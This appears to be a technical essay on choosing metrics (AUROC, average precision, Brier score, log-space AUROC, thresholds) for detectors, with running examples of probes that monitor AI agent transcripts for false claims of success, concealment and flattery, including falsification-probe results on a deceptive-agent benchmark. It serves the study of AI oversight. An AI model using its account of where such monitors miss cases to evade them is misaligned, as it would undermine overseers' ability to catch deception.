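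Even when every label has a high AUROC, the average doesn't show how a detector performs at strict thresholds. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) sorted texts into four classes: written by a person, written by a person and polished by a language model, written by a model, and written by a model and then "humanised" to evade detection. They reported macro-averaged AUROC alongside each class's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows their detector, RACE, and three of the twelve they compared it with. All figures are percentages.

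| Detector | Macro AUROC | TPR, human | TPR, polished | TPR, model-written | TPR, humanised | Mean TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.2 | 99.4 | 68.1 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| DeTeCtive | 95.7 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 44.0 |
| LF-Motifs | 98.2 | 96.7 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| RACE | 98.0 | 99.0 | 83.6 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 83.1 |

DeTeCtive's macro AUROC is 3.5 points higher than RoBERTa's, yet it finds no polished or model-written texts at this false positive rate. Tied scores may explain this. If more than 1% of the other texts share the highest score, any threshold that flags a text will exceed the limit. LF-Motifs's macro AUROC is 0.21 points higher than RACE's, but this gap is only about 1.6 times the standard deviation across RACE's three training runs. RACE leads by 5.8 points in mean TPR, which is about ten times the corresponding standard deviation.

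The two measures also diverged when Li and colleagues trained the detectors on three genres and tested them on a fourth. On the "Writing" genre, RACE had a macro AUROC of 86.2%, 12 points lower than in the main test, and a mean TPR of 30.8%, 52 points lower. The drop in TPR would be much more informative to a team that cannot tolerate many false accusations.

### Rare labels and labels with no positives

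The AUROC of a rare label is also uncertain because it rests on few positives. Hand and Till cite a formula by Hanley and McNeil for the standard error (SE). In its usual form, for an AUROC of A measured on P positives and N negatives,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the chance that two random positives both score above the same random negative. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. For an AUROC of 0.85 in a collection of 10,000 transcripts, the formula gives:

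| Positives | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.012 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.034 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

When negatives are this plentiful, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.85 is about 0.24 divided by the square root of the number of positives. Adding more negative transcripts barely reduces it, while quadrupling the number of positives halves it.

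Because the macro average gives every label the same weight, most of its uncertainty usually comes from the rarest ones. For the AUROCs of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.61, the standard errors are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.043. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the macro average is

√(0.005² + 0.010² + 0.043²) / 3 ≈ 0.015

Flattery carries only 8% of the labels but contributes 94% of the variance (the square of the standard error).

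The errors are not quite independent, because every label uses the same transcripts. Hand and Till recommend the *bootstrap* for M, and it works for the macro average too. The evaluator draws 10,000 transcripts at random, with replacement, from the original 10,000 and recomputes the average. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results give an interval. To compare two sets of detectors, the evaluator computes the difference between their averages on each sample. If a label has only three positives, about 5% of the samples will contain none of them, and the label's AUROC will be undefined on those samples.

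A label without positives has no AUROC, because there are no pairs to count. *Overview of BirdCLEF+ 2025*, by Cañas, Kahl and colleagues, describes a contest with this problem, in which teams identified birds, amphibians, mammals and insects in five-second clips recorded in a Colombian valley. The training data covered 206 species, some of which never occur in the test recordings. The rules, reproduced in WILDLABS's *BirdCLEF+ 2025* (2025), specify a macro-averaged AUROC that skips classes without positives. The 2026 contest used the same metric, according to Benhamou's *BirdCLEF+ 2026*. Klinck, one of the 2025 organisers, says that averaging AUROC over classes puts the focus on "core classification quality, rather than thresholding methods".

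Skipping labels without positives is hard to avoid, but it changes what the average measures. If the test set had contained no flattery, the macro average for the invented collection would have been 0.97 instead of 0.85. False alarms on a skipped label also don't lower the average, so a BirdCLEF entry could give an absent frog a high score in every clip without losing any points. An evaluator can reveal these false alarms by reporting how many items each skipped label's detector flags.

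The average can cover different labels in two parts of the same test set. BirdCLEF showed entrants their scores on a random third of the test set during the contest and used the other two-thirds for the final ranking. If a species occurred in only three recordings, and the organisers assigned each recording at random, there would be about a 30% chance that the first third contained none of them. The scores shown during the contest would then leave out a species that counted in the final ranking.

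The contest average also hid a weak group. The winning entry scored 0.930, but the best 25 entries had a mean AUROC of only 0.667 on the three insect classes, compared with 0.840 on amphibians and 0.936 on birds. Raising the insect score to the level of the birds would be a large improvement for an entomologist, but it would add 0.8 points to an average over 100 species, less than the 0.9 points that separated the top ten entries.

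### Why rare labels are hard to learn

Rare labels make both training and measurement harder. Wu and colleagues study how far a model's macro AUROC on new data can fall below the level expected from its training results. They measure the imbalance of label k by τ_k, the share of training items in the smaller of its two groups, positives or negatives. τ_k is 0.5 for a perfectly balanced label and 0.005 for the flattery label in the invented collection.

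They compare three ways of training a model. Ordinary training gives every item the same weight, so a detector for flattery can do well by attending almost entirely to the 9,950 negatives. Reweighted training gives the positives as a group the same weight as the negatives as a group. Pairwise training penalises the model whenever a positive does not score sufficiently far above a negative. For reweighted and pairwise training, the upper limit that Wu and colleagues prove for the shortfall depends on

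(1/√n) × (1/K) × Σ √(1/τ_k)

where n is the number of training items. If positives are the smaller group, n × τ_k is simply the number of positives, so the expression is the average over labels of 1/√(positives). With the invented collection as training data, the three terms are 0.050 for false claims, 0.071 for concealment and 0.141 for flattery. Their average is 0.087, and more than half of it comes from flattery. For ordinary training, the limit has an additional factor of 1 divided by the smallest τ_k, which is 200 here.

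These limits are often above 1, so they can't predict AUROC. They suggest that reweighting should help most when some labels are very rare, and the experiments mostly support this. Wu and colleagues trained linear models on ten datasets, and reweighted training beat ordinary training on nine. On corel5k, a set of 5,000 images with 374 labels, reweighting raised macro AUROC from 0.570 to 0.665. On a set of music recordings in which every τ_k was at least 0.25, the gain was 0.0002. Pairwise training did about as well as reweighting on the datasets where both finished, but would have taken more than a week on the four largest.

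This may help explain why balancing the training mix in *RadSight* barely changed macro AUROC. The *RadSight* questions had only about 4.2 negatives per positive, although the model was much more complex than a linear one.

The results on the rarest labels call for some caution. In corel5k, the rarest label has only one positive image. If that image is in the test data, the detector has trained without a positive example, and if it is in the training data, the label's AUROC is undefined because the test data contains no positives.

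### Equal weight as a value judgement

A macro average gives every label equal weight, so it depends on how someone drew up the list of labels. Suppose a team divides false claims of success into five labels, for claims about files, tests, emails, purchases and bookings, and each new label has the original AUROC of 0.98. The macro average over the seven labels rises from 0.85 to 0.92. If the team instead divides flattery into five labels, each with an AUROC of 0.61, the average falls from 0.85 to 0.71. Neither change makes the detectors better or worse at finding either behaviour. Merging labels reduces their combined weight. *Falcon* combines child abuse and animal abuse, so the two together get the weight of one category.

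Missed cases also do more harm for some labels than for others. A team that considers false claims of success twice as serious as the other behaviours could give them twice the weight, which would make the average 0.88. It should choose the weights before it sees the results, so that it can't pick ones that favour its preferred detector. Weighting by prevalence is also a value judgement, since it treats common but minor behaviours as more important than rare but serious ones.

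Equal weights are easiest to defend when the labels are at a similar level of detail and there is no good reason to rank them by importance. They also make sense in a contest like BirdCLEF, where the organisers' stated aim was to emphasise species and a rare species may matter most for conservation.

### What to print beside the average

A short table can show most of what the macro average leaves out. For the invented collection, it might look like this:

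| Label | Positives | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 400 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Concealment | 200 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Flattery (worst) | 50 | 0.61 | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| **Macro average** | | **0.85** | **0.82 to 0.88** |

The interval for the macro average, 0.82 to 0.88, describes only sampling error. It doesn't show the range of AUROCs for typical labels, and no label in this table has an AUROC in that interval.

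With hundreds of labels, the full table can go in an appendix or a data file. The main text should still give the lowest AUROC and its label, the number of labels in the average, and the names of any labels the evaluator skipped. If two evaluators skip different labels, their averages cover different sets of labels, but a reader with both full tables can recalculate the averages over the labels common to both.

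A confidence interval matters most for the label with the lowest AUROC, because the lowest of many noisy values is often low partly by chance. If ten labels all had a true AUROC of 0.85 and ten positives each, the lowest measured value would average about 0.73. Before concluding that a detector is weak, the evaluator should collect more positives for that label and retest the detector on the new positives.

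## AUROC compared with other summaries

All three labels in the invented collection are rare, so many researchers would report *average precision* for each instead of AUROC. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the items from highest score to lowest, calculates the precision at each positive (the share of positives among the items from the top of the list through that one) and takes the mean. The result is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, so researchers often call it AUPRC.

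The earlier detector scored three positives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negatives 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its precision is 1/1 at the first positive, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so its average precision is 0.81. With ten copies of each negative, the three precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and average precision drops to 0.47, while AUROC stays at 0.833.

### The floor of average precision

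A detector that ranks items at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever the prevalence. Its average precision is about equal to the prevalence, because any stretch of a random ranking contains positives in about the same proportion as the whole collection. The chance level is therefore 0.04 for false claims, 0.02 for concealment and 0.005 for flattery. An average precision of 0.30 would be 60 times the chance level for flattery, but worse than chance for a label that half the items carry.

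*SS-DPPN* (2025), which describes a model for heart-sound recordings, reports one AUPRC of 0.911 alongside its random baseline of 0.535. On a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1, this result is (0.911 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535), or 0.81. Without the baseline, a reader might think 0.911 is a much stronger result than it is.

The floor also makes average precision hard to compare between labels or test sets. The macro average over the three labels has a floor of 0.022, which changes whenever someone adds a label or collects more ordinary transcripts.

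### The case for average precision

The usual argument for average precision is that the false positive rate (FPR) divides false alarms by the number of negatives. When negatives are plentiful, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, a low FPR can go with many false alarms. Suppose a flattery detector finds 40 of the 50 cases of flattery in 10,000 transcripts, at an FPR of 2%. If the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.98. But 2% of the 9,950 transcripts without flattery is 199 false alarms, so only one flagged transcript in six contains flattery. Unlike AUROC, average precision would reveal this high share of false alarms.

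That is a good reason to look at precision. Researchers often generalize it to the rule that average precision is the better metric whenever classes are unequal. For example, *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) chooses its classification probe by the highest AUPRC because many abnormalities are rare.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when a condition is rare. AUROC measures how well scores separate people with the condition from people without it, and no AUROC value guarantees that a model is useful, whatever the prevalence. Average precision tends to be lower for rare conditions because it measures something else, so the lower number does not mean that AUROC overstated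 performance.

The two metrics can give very different results. For example, two invented detectors for concealment, V and W, are each tested on 200 positives and 9,800 negatives. V scores 180 positives above every negative and spreads the other 20 evenly among all the negatives. W spreads all 200 positives evenly among the top-scoring 10% of negatives.

| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
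| Average precision | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Cases found in the 200 highest-scoring transcripts | 180 | 34 |
| Transcripts to read to find 190 of the 200 cases | about 4,850 | about 1,120 |

By average precision, V is clearly the better detector. That is the right choice for a team that can read 200 transcripts, but a team that has to find nearly every case should choose W. AUROC can't help either team choose between the two.

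### How the two metrics weight mistakes

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain this difference with three theorems. The first writes both metrics in terms of the false positive rate. Set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn, and write FPR(t) for the false positive rate at threshold t, F(t) for the share of all items flagged there, and π for the prevalence. Then

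AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

where both means run over the positives. AUROC gives every false positive the same weight. Average precision divides by the share of items flagged, so a given false positive rate counts ten times as much at a threshold that flags 1% of the items as at one that flags 10%. The formula also gives the floor. In a random ranking, FPR(t) equals F(t), so the ratio is 1 and average precision equals π.

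The second theorem is about correcting single mistakes, where a mistake is a negative ranked directly above a positive. Swapping the two always puts exactly one more pair in the right order, so AUROC rises by 1 / (positives × negatives), or about one two-millionth for concealment.

According to the theorem, correcting a mistake raises average precision more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. If the top two transcripts are a negative and then a positive, swapping them raises the precision at that positive from 1/2 to 1. If the 150th positive is ranked 1,001st, swapping it with a negative directly above it raises the precision at that positive from 150/1,001 to 150/1,000. The first swap raises average precision over 3,000 times as much as the second.

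The theorem doesn't hold for every ranking, however. Moving a positive up one place from place k raises its precision by the old precision divided by k − 1, so fixing a lower mistake can raise precision more if precision is higher further down the list. Suppose a ranking has four negatives, then four positives, a negative and a positive. Swapping the first positive with the negative just above it raises precision at that positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Swapping the last positive with the negative just above it raises precision there from 5/10 to 5/9, a gain of 0.056. In a useful detector, precision normally falls further down the list, so the theorem is a good guide in practice.

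Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking even when positives aren't rare. If V and W had only 200 negatives each, spread in the same way, their average precisions would be 0.97 and 0.91, and V would still lead. Rarity makes this weighting much stronger, because the share of items flagged near the top becomes very small, but an evaluator can't infer from rarity whether the top is the part that matters.

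### Groups with different prevalences

A preference for the top of the ranking can also favour one group of items over another. McDermott and colleagues' third theorem applies to a collection with two groups, where the model's scores are perfectly calibrated for the group with fewer positives. As that group's prevalence approaches zero, the probability approaches one that the repair which most raises average precision involves only items from the other group.

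This happens because calibrated scores for a low-prevalence group are mostly low. At a prevalence of 1%, at most 2% of the group can score 0.5 or higher, since at least half of the items with such scores must be positive. At 5%, the limit is 10%. Most of the items at the top of the combined ranking therefore come from the group with more positives, as do the ranking corrections that raise average precision most.

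The researchers simulated this with two groups whose prevalences were 5% and 1%. Both started with an AUROC of about 0.85. In one simulation, they repaired 50 mistakes one at a time, always choosing the repair that most raised the metric being tested, either AUROC or average precision. In another, they made small random changes to the ranking and kept the version that scored best on that metric. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Choosing by average precision favoured the 5% group, and in the second simulation the AUROC of the 1% group fell.

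These groups were very small, with 200 items each in the first simulation and 100 in the second. A group of 100 items with a prevalence of 1% has about one positive, so its AUROC depends almost entirely on where that item ranks. Each simulation was repeated on 20 random datasets, so the direction of the effect is convincing, but its size could be quite different in larger groups.

They also trained models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care. For each dataset, they compared groups by sex and by race, and tested whether models with high overall average precision tended to favour the higher-prevalence group more than models with high overall AUROC did. The results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalences, and clearer where the prevalences differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the ratio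 of the prevalences (rank correlation 0.905).

That correlation rests on eight points from only four datasets. The largest ratio was 2.8, for women and men in the income data, compared with 5 in the simulations. The evidence supports a tendency that evaluators should check for by computing the metric separately for each group.

### Choosing by use

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and average precision should depend on how the model will be used. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, for screening where missed cases do serious harm, and for sharing scarce help fairly among groups. They recommend average precision when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the most promising candidates matter. They do not object to reporting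 both.

Their advice on screening needs a qualification. Average precision is a poor measure when missing a case has serious consequences, but AUROC gives no extra weight to positives with low scores, so it is the same for V and W. A team that must find nearly every case would do better to compare how many items it has to read to reach the recall it needs.

An evaluator who wants to limit false alarms may not want average precision either. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for such a task because even a small FPR can mean many false positives among the detections. It also rejects average precision, which is high when there are few false positives at each level of recall. The task was to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false detections under a limit, so the paper averages recall over such limits instead.

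The belief that AUPRC is better than AUROC whenever classes are imbalanced is nevertheless common. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, using language models to narrow down the candidates, and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. One frequently cited source argues that precision-recall curves can be more informative than ROC curves under imbalance, but it doesn't say the same of the areas under them. After McDermott and colleagues published their findings, *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) still listed AUPRC among the most reliable general-purpose measures for imbalanced data.

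### Hand's objection to AUROC

Another criticism of AUROC applies even when positives and negatives are equally common. Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that the relative weight AUROC gives to false positives and false negatives depends on the classifier being evaluated.

His argument starts from an evaluator who doesn't yet know how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, and let R(c) be the average cost per item at the best threshold for those costs. The evaluator could decide how plausible each value of c is and average R(c) accordingly. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average, but with weights that come from the classifier's scores. For calibrated scores,

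AUROC = 1 − mean of R(s) / (2π(1 − π))

where the mean runs over the scores s of all items, so each item's score serves as a value of c.

Suppose one false-claim detector gives a score of 0.08 to 5,000 transcripts, including all 400 false claims, and 0 to the rest. Another gives 0.5 to 800 transcripts, including all 400 false claims, and 0 to the rest. Both are calibrated. The zeros add nothing to the mean, because false alarms carry no penalty when c is 0 and neither detector gives a false claim a zero. AUROC therefore measures the first detector only at c = 0.08, where a miss is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second only at c = 0.5, where the two errors are equally bad. The second detector is better by any standard, but if two detectors were closer, the difference in how the errors are weighted could determine which one has the higher AUROC.

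Hand considers this nonsensical, because the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm depends on the problem, not the classifier. His alternative, the *H measure*, uses the same distribution of relative harm for every classifier. This distribution was originally a bell-like curve centred on equal harm, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes an asymmetric default for unequal classes.

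Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from reading AUROC as an average cost at the best thresholds. AUROC means the same thing for every classifier when read as the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative. They also doubt that users can always find the best threshold, and show that AUROC has a consistent cost interpretation if the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item.

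Hand later accepted that AUROC is consistent in one practical setting. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, consider screening, where a team investigates a fixed share of the items, starting from the highest scores. The team's budget then determines how many items it flags, and the threshold follows from that. If the budget is unknown and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the expected recall is

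average TPR = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

For both V and W, this is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.95, or 94.1%.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos still think this use of AUROC is seldom appropriate, because hardly anyone is as likely to investigate almost everything as almost nothing. A team that expects to read between 100 and 500 of the 10,000 transcripts can instead average recall over that range, which gives 86% for V and 25% for W.

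### Two questions about the decision

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use two questions to choose a metric. The first is whether the user can decide about each item independently or has a budget, a fixed quota to fill, as when a hospital allocates intensive-care beds. The second is whether the threshold or quota is known when the evaluator compares models. The March 2026 version of the paper arranges the common metrics as follows.

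| | Independent decisions | Fixed quota |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold or quota uncertain** | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, average precision |
| **Threshold or quota known** | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision or recall among the top K items |

*Net benefit* is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms, with the false alarms weighted by their relative harm. Accuracy belongs in the same category, but it weights false alarms and misses equally.

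The same transcript detector can belong in either column. If it feeds a queue for reviewers with limited hours, the quota column applies, because whether they read a transcript depends on how the others scored. If the software blocks every response that scores above the threshold, each decision is independent of the other scores, so the other column applies.

Flores and colleagues think that most real uses involve independent decisions and an uncertain threshold. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, record the metrics in 2,610 papers from the 2024 conferences ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). More than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at ICML and FAccT used accuracy, while AUROC was the most common metric at CHIL. The Brier score and log loss, which they recommend for the most common case, appeared in fewer than 15%.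 The language model may have misread some papers, but the gap between recommendation and practice is too large for occasional errors to explain. It is less clear whether the gap is a mistake, because the survey only counted metrics, and the claim that most papers concerned independent decisions is the researchers' own judgement.

### The Brier score and log loss

Both recommended metrics test the scores as probabilities. Write y for the correct answer, 1 or 0, and s for the score. Then

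Brier score = mean of (y − s)²

log loss = mean of −log(probability given to the correct answer)

Lower is better for both. A negative with a score of 0.3 contributes a squared error of 0.09 to the Brier score, and a positive with the same score contributes 0.49.

The case for the Brier score and log loss uses the same misclassification costs as Hand's argument, c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, but with weights that don't depend on the model. Suppose the user flags every item that scores at least c, which is the best policy if the scores are calibrated. A negative with a score of 0.3 is then a false alarm whenever c is 0.3 or lower. Its average cost over all values of c from 0 to 1 is 0.3²/2, which is half its squared error. The same is true of every item, so the Brier score is twice the average cost when all values of c are equally likely. Log loss also averages these costs, but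 with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). This weight is about 25 times as large at c = 0.01, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as at c = 0.5.

The Brier score and log loss also detect when probabilities are too high or too low overall, which ranking metrics cannot. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and suppose that all its probabilities are divided by 100. Doctors using the model would then advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery. AUROC and average precision would stay the same, but the Brier score and log loss would get much worse.

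The Brier score can be misleadingly small for rare labels. Giving every transcript a concealment score of 0.02 gives a Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, without using the transcripts. Flores and colleagues suggest rescaling the score so that a naive baseline like this gets 0% and a perfect model gets 100%.

A second problem is that few users consider every possible cost plausible. Flores and colleagues therefore derive bounded versions that average only over a chosen range of costs. They tested these on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose predicted risk is above a threshold, and recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. One of the models, built with XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), used an internal threshold of 2% during training.

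| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | Brier score, 1.66%–3% | Log loss, 1.66%–3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost with 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

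The last model ranks worst of the four on the ordinary Brier score and log loss, best on the bounded versions of both, and third on AUROC. A doctor who will only use thresholds between 1.66% and 3% has good reason to prefer it, although all four models separate the women only slightly better than chance.

The Brier score and log loss are less suitable for comparing the kinds of detectors often used to monitor AI systems. A probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives will usually give scores far too high for a label with a prevalence of 0.5%, and the difference between a language model's "Yes" and "No" logits is not a probability. If the team will choose a threshold from test data, the Brier score would penalise a detector for the scale of its scores, which nobody will use. The Brier score becomes informative once the team has recalibrated every detector on separate data.

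### Concentrating on low false positive rates

AUROC can also be modified to focus on the thresholds a team might use. In ordinary AUROC, false positive rates below 1% cover only one hundredth of the horizontal axis. The falsification probe with an AUROC of 0.979 could therefore miss most cases at a 1% false positive rate, and this would reduce its AUROC very little.

*Partial AUROC* uses only part of the curve, such as the part with an FPR from 0 to 0.1. Dividing the area under that part by the width of the FPR range gives the average TPR within it, which is 0.905 for V and 0.50 for W. Without the division, the result can be hard to interpret. Van Calster and colleagues calculate a partial AUROC of 0.14 for ADNEX over the region with a TPR of at least 0.8. This seems very low next to the model's full AUROC of 0.91, but the highest possible value was 0.20.

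Even partial AUROC gives most of its weight to the upper end of its FPR range. *Log-space AUROC* corrects this by putting FPR on a logarithmic axis, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) uses it over FPRs from 0.001 to 0.1 to compare detectors for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Rates from 0.001 to 0.01 take up half of that range on the logarithmic axis, but only 9% on an ordinary one.

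They chose this metric because a detector has to work at low false positive rates to be usable in production, and ordinary AUROC does not reliably show whether it does. The TPR at a single FPR was too noisy for their comparisons. If we also divide log-space AUROC by the width of its range, V scores 0.90 and W scores 0.21, a much larger gap than with partial AUROC.

A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the evaluator has to choose a lower limit for the FPR. Moving that limit from 0.001 to 0.0001 would lower W's score from 0.21 to 0.14. The test set also has to contain enough negatives. With 9,800 of them, an FPR of 0.001 corresponds to about ten transcripts, so a few unusual negatives can noticeably change the result. If there were only 500, a single false alarm would give an FPR of 0.002, which is above the limit.

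The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on the kind of negatives in the test set. Cunningham and colleagues included many harmless prompts that look harmful, and expected the FPR to be significantly higher on these than on typical user requests. An FPR of 0.1 on such a set may therefore correspond to a much lower rate in production.

Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUROC because a tolerable error rate depends on prevalence. In the invented collection, which has 200 cases of concealment, a 1% limit on the FPR allows 98 false alarms. If concealment were ten times rarer, the same limit would allow about 100 false alarms for 20 cases. The objection also applies to the log-space version. Both metrics concentrate on strict thresholds, but neither measures the share of flagged transcripts that are false alarms, so the original argument for precision still applies.

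## Choosing thresholds and reporting missed cases

A team must pick a threshold before using a detector. AUROC alone does not determine the detector's true positive rate (TPR) at that threshold, even when the team has fixed the false positive rate (FPR).

### Miss rates behind one AUROC

Suppose the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, use this model to relate AUROC to d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. AUROC fixes d′, and d′ fixes the TPR at any FPR:

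d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

TPR = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an AUROC of 0.95, d′ is 2.33. A threshold with an FPR of 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score of the negatives. This is also the mean score of the positives, so the detector catches half of them. At an FPR of 0.1%, it catches 22%.

The answer is different for other score distributions. V, the earlier concealment detector, ranks 90% of its positives above every negative, while W spreads all of its positives among the top-scoring 10% of negatives.

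| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.95 | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Bell curves | 0.95 | 22% | 50% | 75% |
| W | 0.95 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Bell curves | 0.99 | 58% | 83% | 95% |

At the two stricter limits, V catches more than the detector with an AUROC of 0.99.

When positives are very rare, even a 1% FPR is too high for most teams. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts carry a label. At a 1% FPR, the bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.95 finds about 50 of them, along with 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes per transcript, reviewers would need more than 800 hours to read everything it flags. An FPR of 0.1% cuts the reading to about 85 hours, but the detector misses 78 of the 100.

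### Turns and transcripts in AgentDecept

Zhang and colleagues tested their probes on 332 transcripts of Gemini agents from AgentDecept, a set of 477 tasks in simulated everyday apps. They tested the falsification probe alone and a combined detector that fires when any of the three probes crosses its threshold.

| | Positives | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 2% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
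| Falsification probe | 37 | 0.979 | 7 (18.9%) | 21 (56.8%) | 37 (100%) |
| All three probes | 39 | 0.943 | 7 (17.9%) | 14 (35.9%) | 29 (74.4%) |

The combined target adds only two positives, far too few to evaluate the concealment and equivocation probes. At a 2% false positive rate, the combined detector caught 14 transcripts, while the falsification probe alone caught 21. This is probably because the 2% limit covers false positives from all three probes together, so each probe needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

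These false positive rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of 16-turn transcripts without falsification would contain at least one.

The AUROC suggests that the true share is much lower. Every positive that the probe missed scored below every negative transcript that it flagged, so each such pair is in the wrong order. At the 1% threshold the probe missed 30 of the 37 positives, which means that

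(30/37) × (share of negative transcripts flagged) ≤ 1 − 0.979

The share of negative transcripts with a false alarm is therefore at most 2.6%, or 7 of 295, if the AUROC and the detection rates use the same transcript scores. One explanation is that false alarms cluster in a few transcripts. At the 5% threshold, the probe missed no positive transcripts, so the same reasoning gives no upper limit, and the share could be far above 5%. Reporting the FPR per transcript would have given the share directly.

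### Detectors that never fire

A detector can also rank items fairly well yet never flag one. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) describes a student project that trained a small network to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays, using only 7,200 low-resolution training images and no graphics processor. On 12,000 test images, the macro-averaged AUROC was 0.729, and every label's AUROC was better than chance. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the network made no positive predictions for 11 of the 14 labels, and the average recall over all 14 was 1.9%.

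Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, had an AUROC of 0.830 and a recall of zero. It appears in 2.7% of the X-rays, so a calibrated score of 0.3 would be below the threshold even though it meant 11 times the usual risk. If its scores follow bell curves, a threshold with a 10% FPR would catch about 53% of the enlarged hearts.

The Brier score didn't show the problem either. It was 0.0453, only slightly better than the 0.0472 that a model gets by always predicting each label's prevalence, though it looks excellent on its own. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy recommend choosing a separate threshold for each label on validation data instead of training a larger network. That should work for the common findings. But their validation set has 800 images, and at the test set's prevalences it would contain about nine cases of pneumonia and two of hernia, too few to choose a threshold reliably.

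A better threshold also cannot separate classes whose scores overlap. Barrios and Barrios tested 14 open models on pairs of scenes, one safe and one unsafe, and compared how the models ranked the scenes with how they labelled them. In one pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, first from above a rail yard and then while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave the first scene an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the second 26.9%. It ranked the scenes correctly, but at a threshold of 50% it labels both safe.

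Barrios and Barrios took the two models that ranked this benchmark's scenes best and measured the gap between the share of pairs each model ranked correctly and the accuracy of its labels. One shared threshold, chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half, would close 32% to 45% of that gap. Most of the rest came from safe and unsafe scenes with similar scores, which only a better detector can separate.

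### Setting a threshold from costs

If a team can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the scores are calibrated, the best threshold follows directly. Flagging an item that has probability p of carrying the label risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Leaving it alone risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

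Flores and colleagues state the same result as a theorem, with the penalties scaled to add up to 1. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that ratio, a team that spends five minutes on each false alarm would be willing to read for about four hours to avoid one miss.

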